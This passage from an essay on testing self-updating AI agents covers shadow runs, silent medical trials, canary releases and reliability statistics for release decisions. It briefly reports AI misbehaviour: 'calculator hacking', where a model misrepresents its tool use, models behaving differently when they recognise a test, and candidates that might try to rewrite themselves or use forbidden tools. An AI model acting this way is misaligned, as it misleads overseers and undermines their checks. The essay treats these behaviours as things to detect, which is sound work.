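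| Copy the environment | The effects of its actions inside the copied software | The reactions of customers, markets and outside companies |
| Allow real reads and block writes | Whether it copes with today's data | Anything that depends on its own earlier writes |

Judging the candidate one step at a time usually takes the fewest resources. Before each step, the harness gives the candidate the incumbent's real history and has it propose only the next action. In the lamp case, the harness would record the improper payment at step 2. At step 3 it would show the candidate a conversation in which the incumbent had asked for the photo, so the misleading series of repeated payments would never start.

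The best evidence for this approach comes from OpenAI, although it used stored conversations rather than live ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut conversations off after a user message, had the next model write the reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. They used these counts to forecast how the model would behave after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time.

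The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Using an older model's conversations mattered less. An operator who judges single steps should therefore first check that the candidate gets the same tools and files it would have in service.

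Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns of a conversation. This is encouraging, but their forecasts were about chat. An agent that pays out money can create situations that the incumbent never would, such as a customer returning with a second false claim because the first one worked.

Simulated replies let the candidate continue down its own path, with another model making up what the tools would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. They showed a judging model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator was given the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at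 the time, a store of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services.

Those replies were realistic but not necessarily correct. A simulator can generate a customer who accepts a refund and leaves, but the shop can't use it to find out how many customers would start claiming water damage once they heard about the rule.

A copied environment keeps its own record of what the candidate does. If the shop copies its order database and attaches a payment system with pretend money, the candidate sees the first $40 on the account when it looks again, and doesn't pay a second time at step 3. AURA's coding agents similarly work in a cloned repository so that they can make changes without touching the live code. But a copy goes out of date, and nobody outside it reacts to what the agent does. The trading agents in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* make pretend trades at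 live market quotes, so the prices, timing and rejected orders are real, but their orders never move the price.

In the lamp table, the candidate's reads are real and its writes are blocked, which produces those contradictions. The shop can reduce them by storing the blocked writes separately and adding them to what the candidate reads, so that it sees the refund in the account. The shop should also check that the reads are harmless, because opening a one-time link uses it up, and querying an outside fraud service may disclose a customer's details.

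A sensible approach for the refund agent is to judge single steps on every case, then run the cases with a payment disagreement through a copied environment to see how they turn out. Customers' reactions will still be unknown until the candidate handles some real requests in a canary release.

### Other ways a shadow run can mislead

Shadow actions sometimes have real effects. F22 Labs, a software company, warns that copied requests can duplicate database entries, trigger emails and expose personal information. Before the run, the operator should have the candidate attempt a refund on a dummy account and confirm that no money moves and no email arrives. Shared memory is easier to overlook. If the candidate saves its photo note where the incumbent can read it, the incumbent can start following the new rule before anyone has released it.

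The correct answer may also arrive late. *DEPLOYR* describes software that Stanford's hospital system uses to run medical models silently. The software stores each prediction and pairs it with the outcome once the outcome is known. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, that takes up to a month. Evidence of refund fraud can take as long. When the incumbent refuses a claim, the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest, in which case it cannot tell whether the candidate would have been right to pay.

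Many operators use human decisions as the correct answers instead. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check agents' output. But people often disagree, as Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) when they had clinical research staff grade side effects from the same cancer notes by hand. The staff's agreement was between 0.22 and 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A candidate that matched any one of them perfectly would still have disagreed with most of the others.

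*High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several experts, further tests, or later outcomes where they exist. The shop could have two clerks decide each disputed refund separately, without knowing which version proposed what.

Running a second version adds to the computing bill, but the amount can be small. DEPLOYR's silent trial lasted five weeks and cost less than $300 in cloud computing, and Gallifant and colleagues' system cost about two cents a note. Human review costs more. A clerk who spent three minutes on each of the refund candidate's 120 daily disagreements would need six hours a day.

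Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the shadow environment should resemble the real one as closely as possible.

### Tesla's shadow mode

The best-known shadow run is Tesla's. In October 2016, the company announced that every car it was building would carry the hardware for full self-driving. Elon Musk told reporters that the software would run in "shadow mode" while people drove. Tesla would record what the software would have done, compare this with what happened, including in crashes, and use the statistics to persuade regulators that the system was safe.

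At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla ran the network silently in customers' cars, collected the cases it got wrong, retrained it, and repeated the process several times before letting the predictions affect the driving.

A shadow run is unusually well suited to testing predictions of cut-ins. Within seconds the other car either changes lane or does not, and a silent prediction cannot influence which it does. Musk's broader claim is much harder to support because it runs into the lamp problem. If the software would have braked earlier than the driver did, the road would have looked different a few seconds later, but the cameras recorded only what happened after the driver's choice.

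In these accounts, Tesla describes using shadow mode to improve a component, which does not establish that the whole system drives safely. Tesla does not appear to have published the comparison Musk described, with the number of miles driven in shadow, the number of disagreements, and how often the software was right. Its public safety reports instead give miles per crash with driver assistance switched on, which is evidence about the system under human supervision.

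### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have published much more. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as other names for this. It also identifies a major gap in local evidence of how well and how safely such products perform.

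*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the most striking failure. Its model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. On stored images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

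The predictions were faulty mainly because the training images were JPEGs and the trial images were PNGs. Converting the trial images to JPEGs raised the score to 0.84. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side had almost no effect. After retraining on both sets of data, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial. A replay would have missed the fault because the stored images were already JPEGs. No clinician saw the faulty predictions, so they could not affect anyone's treatment.

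Most reported drops in performance are smaller. DEPLOYR silently ran 12 models that predict whether a blood test result will be abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live patients than on stored records, by between 0.01 (calcium) and 0.08 (sodium). The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results.

*From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65. One probable cause was a change in how staff filled in forms. The model relied most on the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of forms marked "None Given" fell from about 13–15% to 5–6% over the years. A clerical change like this could also affect a refund agent.

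El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of medical AI after the development stage and found 18 that met their criteria, only a few of which ran a model silently. Strong results on stored data often failed to hold up in later evaluations. One exception was a study by Schinkel and colleagues, in which a hospital monitored a model's output in real time without showing it to clinicians, and the model's performance stayed stable. With so few studies, nobody can say how often a silent trial will uncover a serious fault. But the burden of running one is small compared with the harm that a model like Kwong's could have done, so this uncertainty is not a good reason to skip it.

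Even a successful silent trial does not show that a tool helps anyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly establish whether pathologists would save time, since they never see the output. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an intermediate outcome that tends to change with the one that matters, but treats randomized trials as the stronger test. A shadow run at the shop likewise will not show whether clerks would check the agent's proposals or approve them without checking.

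### LLM agents run in shadow

There are still few published studies of LLM agents running in shadow, though advice to run them that way is easier to find. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses, and AWS recommends it more generally.

One of the clearest results comes from Gallifant and colleagues, whose system uses several LLM agents to read clinical notes and identify six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of findings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On stored notes, the system scored 0.92 at detecting current side effects. During three months of silent running in 2025, on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also cover severity, attribution and certainty, so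 the exact size of the fall is unclear, but it looks larger than most of those in the DEPLOYR study. The agents only extract information and take no actions that could change the next note, so this trial avoided the diverging-path problem.

The trading system comes closer to a self-updating agent at work. It learns from experience, makes decisions at live prices with pretend money, and records each decision before anyone knows the outcome. This avoids a common problem with tests on old prices, where the language model may have seen what happened next in its training data. But the pretend trading was the whole deployment, not a trial of each new version beside the old one before release.

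*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow run of a safeguard rather than an agent: a checker that looks for plausible but fabricated output from an LLM agent system in daily use. On its first live run, the checker raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated, and the alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that same day, then ran the checker in shadow for 26 more days, during which it raised no alarms. They had set the rules for excluding unusual days before looking at the data, which makes it harder to dismiss inconvenient results afterwards. The quiet period is good evidence that the checker would not raise constant false alarms, but weak evidence that it would catch a real fabrication, because it flagged none. The evidence that it can catch one comes from six test cases run offline.

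## How much evidence an update needs

The fabrication checker's 26 days without a false alarm are weaker evidence than they look, because a checker that raised one on 11% of days would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a run. A short clean record can rule out high failure rates, but it takes a long one to rule out low rates. This is a problem for self-updating agents, because each update starts a new record.

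### The rule of three

Suppose an agent gets each decision wrong with probability *p*, and one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the value of *p* for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

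After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Regulators require the rule in drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be 1%.

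Each nightly version of the refund agent makes 2,000 decisions before the next one replaces it. A day without errors rules out only failure rates above about 0.15%, or three wrong decisions a day. If the agent updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, each version would make about 417 decisions. Five hours without errors would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, or 14 wrong decisions a day.

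Three wrong refunds of $40 would hardly trouble the shop. Sending a customer's bank details to a stranger would be far worse, so the shop needs a much lower bound on how often errors like that could happen.

| Failure rate to rule out | Decisions needed without a failure | Time the refund agent must stay frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 3.6 hours |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 15 days |
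| Above 0.001% | 300,000 | 150 days |

These figures assume that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If clerks check only 200 of the day's 2,000 decisions, *n* is 200 and the bound rises to 1.5%. If their checks catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 3%.

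The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns driverless cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. According to Strigini (2021), 100 vehicles driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the developer would want to change the software many times in that period. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries gives about 4 million miles. Road tests can therefore provide useful evidence about common harms long before they can about rare ones.

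### What goes wrong when updates keep coming

Testing more updates makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by luck. Suppose a test passes a harmful update 5% of the time. If the refund agent proposed one harmful update a night, the chance that at least one would pass within 30 nights would be 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates its score. Suppose thirty candidates each decide 90% of cases correctly and are tested on 400 cases. If their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 93% by luck alone. An operator who adopts it will think the agent has improved by three points when it hasn't improved. Reusing those 400 cases the next night makes this worse, because the agent may have adapted to them by then. Even a "pass" or "fail" gives it some information about the test.

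Losses too small for any one test to detect can also accumulate, as in the earlier example of a coding agent that edits 1% less with each version.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar's scheme, Evidence-Governed Evolution, addresses all of these problems with one procedure. The operator first sets what to measure and what counts as a pass, then freezes the candidate and draws cases that played no part in creating it. If developers use the results to improve the candidate, the improved version needs a new sample.

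The candidate and a comparison version then work through the same cases, and an evaluator scores each answer between 0 and 1. On at least one main objective, such as deciding claims correctly, the candidate must beat the incumbent by a margin δ large enough to matter in practice. On every protected ability, such as spotting fraud, it must pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that it is no more than ε below a fixed reference version. The reference stays the same when the incumbent is replaced, so a gradual decline eventually shows up.

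The evaluator may be wrong. It is often an AI model, which could give a higher score to an update that makes the agent sound more confident without improving its decisions. Lonkar therefore requires a second fresh sample for calibration. The shop scores these cases twice, once with the AI evaluator and once with a trusted reference procedure, such as two clerks who don't know which version gave which answer. The difference shows how much the AI evaluator overrates the candidate. Each candidate needs its own calibration, because a change in its style can change the evaluator's bias.

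Let d̄ be the candidate's average lead on *n* audit cases according to the AI evaluator, and w̄ the average amount by which the evaluator overstated that lead on *m* calibration cases. Lonkar credits the candidate with a lead of only

L = d̄ − w̄ − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

The last two terms allow for luck in the two samples. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded observations is likely to be from its true value. The calibration term is twice as large for the same number of cases, because the evaluator's error can range from −2 to 2, and the lead only from −1 to 1. The candidate passes if L is at least δ on a main objective and at least −ε on every protected ability. If the result is inconclusive, the incumbent stays.

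The symbol *e* is the error share, the chance of being wrong that the operator allows each of those two terms. For candidate number *j*,

e = 3α / (π² j² R)

where α is the total chance of error the operator will accept over the agent's lifetime and R is the number of tests for each candidate. The formula works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. However many candidates the agent proposes, the shares for all the audit terms add up to at most α/2, and so do those for all the calibration terms. The chance of ever passing a candidate that misses its requirements is therefore at most α. This guarantee becomes expensive, since candidate 100 gets one ten-thousandth of candidate 1's share, and the count never resets.

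Here are the resulting margins for α = 0.05, R = 2 and n = m = 5,000, where one point is 0.01 on the scoring scale:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Error share *e* | 0.76% | 0.000076% |
| Margin for the audit sample | 4.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Margin for calibration | 8.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Total margin | 13.3 points | 22.5 points |
| Lead needed to prove a 5-point improvement | 18.3 points | 27.5 points |

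An agent that already decides 90% of claims correctly can improve by at most ten points, so even a perfect candidate would almost certainly fail. If the shop tolerates a loss of 20 points in a protected ability, candidate 100 must show a gain of 2.5 points to prove that it hasn't lost more than 20. The two samples also use 10,000 requests, which is five days of the refund agent's work. A nightly updater would produce five more versions in that time.

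Larger samples help, but they have to be very large. Lonkar calculates how many cases a test needs to reliably pass a candidate whose true result is ten points better than its threshold, with three tests per candidate. The first candidate needs 84,564 cases per test, which would take 42 days to arrive at the shop, and the hundredth needs 231,929, which would take 116 days. Of the first candidate's 84,564 cases, 67,651 are for calibration, and a clerk who spent three minutes on each would need about 3,400 hours.

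The shop could reduce these margins in three ways. Where software can check the answer exactly, the shop needs no calibration, and candidate 1's margin falls to 4.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the scores vary as much as possible. If the two versions scored differently on only 1.5% of cases, a bound that takes this into account would cut the 4.4 points to about 1.1. Finally, if the shop decided in advance to test no more than 100 candidates, it could give each an equal error share, and the total margin would be about 18 points for every candidate. I expect most practical versions of the scheme to need all three.

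The reference version will eventually become outdated, and replacing it could let in the gradual decline that it was there to prevent. So the new reference must pass its own test against the old one, falling short by no more than a set tolerance ρ. After K replacements, the current version's score Q(A) on a protected ability satisfies

Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K)

where A₀ is the original reference. If ε is two points and each ρ is one point, then after ten replacements the agent can have lost at most 12 points, however many updates it adopted in between. The bound shares the scheme's overall chance of error, α, and holds only while the test and the mix of cases stay the same. It also covers averages, which can hide a rare disaster. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for those.

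A version passes through four states. It starts as a frozen *candidate*, becomes *audit-passed* when it meets the statistical and mandatory requirements, enters *canary* with limited traffic or permissions, and is *committed* as the lasting version. It must stay frozen throughout the canary stage, and the operator must set the canary criteria in advance. Staff who check the results every hour need a statistical method designed for repeated checks, because the results will eventually look good by chance.

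### A simulated test of the scheme

Lonkar tested the statistics in a Monte Carlo experiment, in which a computer repeats a process many times with random numbers. The experiment was entirely synthetic and did not test any deployed agent. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Good candidates raised the main score by 0.25, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of evaluator bias and sample size, with and without calibration.

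| Evaluator's bias in the candidate's favour | Campaigns that accepted a harmful update, without calibration | The same, with calibration | Good updates accepted with calibration, 5,000 cases per sample | The same, 20,000 or 80,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 52.6% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 76.2% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 65.7% | 100% |

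Without calibration, the rule accepted every good update. Sample size made no difference to its harmful acceptances, because a larger sample only measures the biased score more precisely. When each of ten candidates is harmful with probability one half, about three campaigns in 3,000 contain no harmful candidate. At the highest bias, the rule failed in essentially all the others.

Calibration prevented this, but at 5,000 cases it also blocked between a quarter and a half of the good updates. Those three rates should be nearly equal, because calibration subtracts the bias, and nothing obvious in the design explains why they differ. I would therefore trust the exact percentages less than the general finding that small samples block good updates.

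The protection can fail when the evaluator's bias is larger in the audit than in the calibration sample. In a further experiment, Lonkar set the bias at 0.25 in the audit and 0.05 in the calibration sample. With 100,000 cases in each sample, all 3,000 campaigns accepted at least one harmful update. The shop would make the same mistake if it calibrated on routine claims and then audited the agent on disputed ones.

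### When an earlier version's record may count

If every update needs entirely new evidence, a fast-changing agent will never have enough. The obvious remedy is to count some of the evidence from earlier versions, but safety engineers disagree about when this is legitimate. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because old evidence usually still has some relevance after a small change.

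Working out how far to trust a clean record takes some care, even for a system that never changes. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a full set of probabilities for how unreliable the system might be, which few people could justify in such detail. The conservative version requires one or two beliefs that an assessor can defend, and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else.

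In their simplest model, the assessor states only P, the probability that the system contains no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does contain one, it fails at some unknown rate *q*. After T decisions without a mishap, the chance of getting through another kT is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

They then use the value of *q* that makes this chance smallest. If *q* were high, a mishap would probably have happened already, and if it were very low, the next stretch would probably be safe anyway. The worst value lies in between. For 95% confidence, the results look like this, with the refund agent's figures added:

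| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Further operation supported, as a multiple of the past | Refund decisions supported after one clean day |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 10,000 |
| 82% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 400 |
| 7.1% | 0.04 | 80 |

Bishop and colleagues call the supported period the confidence horizon. As it passes without a mishap, the record grows and the horizon lengthens. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification similarly, with confidence at first needed only for a small fleet's first six months, which then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. But the horizon runs out sooner when use expands. If a fleet starts from nothing and adds vehicles at a steady rate, a horizon of 5 times the miles already driven lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the fleet has already been running. The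 same would apply to a shop that steadily gave a new version more of its traffic.

This method suits a driverless truck in a mine much better than an agent that rewrites itself. It assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, that mishaps are independent and equally likely on each decision, and that none has occurred so far. But the agent changes every night, and its use changes when customers learn about a lenient rule and adjust what they claim. Its errors aren't independent, because one bad note can produce a hundred wrong refunds in a morning. An agent handling 2,000 requests a day will also make some mistakes, so to have a record with no mishaps, the shop would have to count only serious events, such as losing more than $1,000 in a day.

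The required starting belief is also implausible, since nobody could be 92% sure that a language model has no relevant faults. Bishop and colleagues say much the same about driverless cars on public roads. They find such confidence plausible for vehicles in simple, controlled settings, where the emergency-stop monitor may be simple enough to verify thoroughly. By the same reasoning, the shop should apply the method to the simple parts of the harness that the agent cannot alter. The agent's memory changes every night, but the code that enforces the daily payment limit stays the same, so that code can build up a record over years.

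For the agent itself, the old version's record counts only to the extent that the operator has reason to believe the update is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) expresses this belief as a probability, *c*. Suppose the old version is known to fail on 0.1% of decisions and the operator is 95% sure that the update is no worse (*c* = 0.95). Before any test of the update, its worst-case expected failure rate is 1 − (0.999 × 0.95), or 5.1%. Almost all of that comes from the 5% doubt, because an update that is worse could fail every time. A longer record for the old version would hardly change the figure.

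Even certainty that the update is better does not justify treating the two versions as interchangeable. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one can produce optimistic predictions once testing begins. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time, while the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 decisions, so it is clearly no worse. After 100 clean tests of the new version, an assessor who reused the old beliefs would be almost certain that it was perfect, because a version that fails half the time would almost never pass them all. But there would still be a 47% chance that the new version was the imperfect one.

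Salako and colleagues also found that, in their driverless-car examples, a longer clean record for the old version at first reduces the testing the new version needs, but beyond a certain point increases it. They explain that a very long record suggests the old version is excellent, and their assumptions allow for an excellent version to have a poor successor. A refund agent with an excellent record may likewise have more to lose from its next update.

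The evidence needed also depends on the kind of change. Adding an independent safety check gives one of the strongest reasons to believe that a new version is no worse, since the system should then fail only where it would have failed before. If an update only sends more claims to a clerk, the shop can reasonably carry over the agent's record on wrong payments. Bug fixes give weaker grounds for that belief, because some introduce new bugs. Updates that an agent writes for itself give even weaker grounds, because in experiments by Shao, Ren and colleagues, agents became less safe while learning from ordinary work.

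*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after a failure has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start counting again. This is a good rule for a self-updating agent, which could otherwise erase any failure from its record by announcing a repair.

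*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example of how much old evidence might be worth when a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the car itself stays the same. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so it gives no comparable figure for an agent that updates itself.

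### Slower updates, stronger evidence

A clean record of any length is consistent with about three failures over a period of the same length, because 3/n multiplied by *n* is always three. More frequent updates therefore increase the number of failures that the operator cannot rule out in a given period. With a new version every five hours, the refund agent could make 14 wrong decisions a day and still be consistent with its clean records, compared with three a day for nightly updates and three a month for monthly updates.

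If an update would save the shop $100 a day, testing it for 15 days costs $1,500 in lost savings. That is worth paying if the update could expose customers' bank details, but not if it only changes how the agent greets them. The shop could let the agent write notes every night but combine those that affect payments into a single candidate for adoption each month. It would then run 12 tests a year instead of 365, each with a larger sample.

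The shop could also log which notes and skills the agent loads for each decision. If a new version rewrites only the skill for reading couriers' tracking pages, and the agent uses that skill in 200 of its 2,000 daily cases, the other 1,800 still run on the same instructions. The agent's record on those cases should carry over, provided the update has not changed how it chooses what to load. The shop would then need fresh evidence only for cases that use the rewritten skill, although at 200 a day, ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take 15 days. This does not work for weight updates, which can affect every decision.

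A business that cannot wait that long has to rely more on limits such as the daily payment cap, which the shop can test without knowing anything about tonight's update.

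## Releasing an update in stages and undoing it

A shadow run cannot show how customers will respond to a new version, so at some point the shop has to let the candidate decide real claims. A payment limit caps the loss from any version, including the candidate. The shop starts with a canary release, which gives the candidate a small share of claims, and increases that share in steps if the results are good. If the results are bad, the shop returns all claims to the incumbent and repairs the damage.

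### Limits on the candidate

Web companies usually limit a canary by its share of traffic. An agent needs more limits than that, because one action, such as refunding a $3,000 sofa, can cost as much as 75 ordinary mistakes. The shop might set these:

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5%, or 100 a day | Few customers meet a fault |
| Customers | Chosen at random, each staying with one version | A refused customer can't try again and reach the other version |
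| Tools | Order lookup, refunds and email | A fault can't spread to addresses or passwords |
| Amounts | $50 a refund and $3,000 a day | The loss has a ceiling even if every decision is wrong |
| Time | Seven days, then back to the incumbent unless a person decides otherwise | A forgotten test ends by itself |

Under these limits the worst possible week would cost $21,000, compared with the $560,000 that an agent handling every request could pay out.

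Companies often release an update first to the people a fault would hurt least. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, sends new software to its employees first and then to customers on its free plan, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). The shop could likewise start with small claims, although a candidate that handles $15 claims well may mishandle $45 ones.

When claims are split at random, a small canary also understates how much customers could exploit a lenient rule once it applied to everyone. If a customer discovers that the candidate doesn't ask for photos and tells twenty friends, about nineteen of them will reach the incumbent, which does ask. The shop should watch for such exploitation again when the candidate handles half of the claims.

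### How long a canary has to run

If the candidate has a fault that appears in 1% of cases, the shop needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (this is the calculation behind the rule of three). How long this takes depends on the candidate's share of the 2,000 daily requests.

| Candidate's share | Cases a day | Time to reach 299 cases | Chance of seeing the fault within one day |
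|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 15 days | 18% |
| 5% | 100 | 3 days | 63% |
| 15% | 300 | 1 day | 95% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 7 hours | Over 99.9% |

An agent that rewrites itself every night would change before a three-day test finished. The shop can either raise the share to about 15%, so that the test finishes within a day, or freeze the candidate for three days. Either way, about three customers would be exposed to this particular fault. But if the candidate got every claim wrong and nobody noticed for a day, the larger share would affect 300 customers instead of 100.

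Freezing is usually better, because the larger share still leaves only one day for complaints to arrive. During the freeze, the agent can keep drafting notes from the day's cases, but the harness should queue them for the next candidate and prevent either current version from loading them. The shop would then test about ten candidates a month, each containing three nights of changes, instead of thirty.

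Seeing a fault once is enough only when a single case is alarming, such as a refund paid into a stranger's account. Ordinary errors are harder to judge because the incumbent makes them too. Suppose the incumbent wrongly pays 1% of claims and the candidate wrongly pays 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the shop needs roughly 800 of the candidate's cases, even if it knows the incumbent's rate well and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the candidate handles 5% of cases, collecting that many takes eight days.

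The shop should also wait after each increase in share, because some evidence arrives late. A customer who never received a refund may complain within two days, but signs of fraud can take a month to appear. The shop can't reasonably hold every update that long, so it could wait a few days at each step and keep the old version ready to restore for a month after full release.

### Automatic halts

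The harness should be able to halt the canary on its own, since a fault may start overnight. Some events justify a halt the first time they happen, such as a payment to the wrong account, an attempt to use a forbidden tool, or an attempt by the candidate to rewrite itself. The shop has to choose a threshold for measures such as the share of claims paid without a photo or the number of decisions that clerks reverse.

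Suppose clerks check all 100 of the candidate's daily cases, and the incumbent normally gets 1% wrong. If three errors in a day trigger a halt, a candidate no worse than the incumbent will cause one on about 8% of days. Raising the threshold to five cuts false alarms to about one day in 300, but a candidate that gets 5% wrong would then avoid a halt on 44% of days. The lower threshold makes more sense here because a false alarm does the shop little harm: the incumbent takes the claims back. Cloudflare lets each of its teams make this choice, and some accept false alarms to catch faults sooner.

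Automatic halts work only for faults that software can detect, such as a server crash or failed tool calls, which the harness can count by itself. A wrong refund looks exactly like a right one in the payment system, so the shop still needs clerks to find bad decisions.

### Data that skips the checks applied to code

Three of the largest recent software failures happened at companies that already released their code in stages. In each case, data sent everywhere at once triggered the failure.

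On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updating its Falcon security program. CrowdStrike tested new code extensively, then released it to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files of detection rules went straight to customers' machines after passing an automatic check.

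The faulty file was one of these. It required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The automatic check passed the file because it was also written for 21. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, which increased CrowdStrike's confidence, but they hadn't tested the part that failed. They accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never read it. The new file required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

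CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been offline, but it didn't fix those that had already crashed. The number of machines online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29. CrowdStrike now sends each rule file to a canary group first and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step.

Google's outage of June 12, 2025 involved a different gap, because the faulty code never ran during its staged release. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. The code was part of the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its quota. Google started releasing it region by region on May 29. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy entry triggered it, and one arrived two weeks later with some fields left blank.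 Google's databases copied the entry around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had disabled the faulty part everywhere within 40. Some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed with it, which is a good reason to make missing data trigger a halt.

A canary for the refund agent could also succeed while barely testing the change. If 2% of requests concern water damage, a candidate with a 5% share will get about two such claims a day. Over a three-day canary, it might use its new rule about photos only six times, or not at all if no such claims arrive. The shop should count only the cases in which the candidate loaded the changed note or skill. It could also send the candidate a larger share of those cases and leave the rest with the incumbent.

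Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 is the closest parallel to a self-updating agent, because the faulty update was automatic. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file of traits to consider, which software regenerates every five minutes and sends to the whole network. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions that morning filled the file with duplicate entries. The file then exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200 traits, causing that software to fail.

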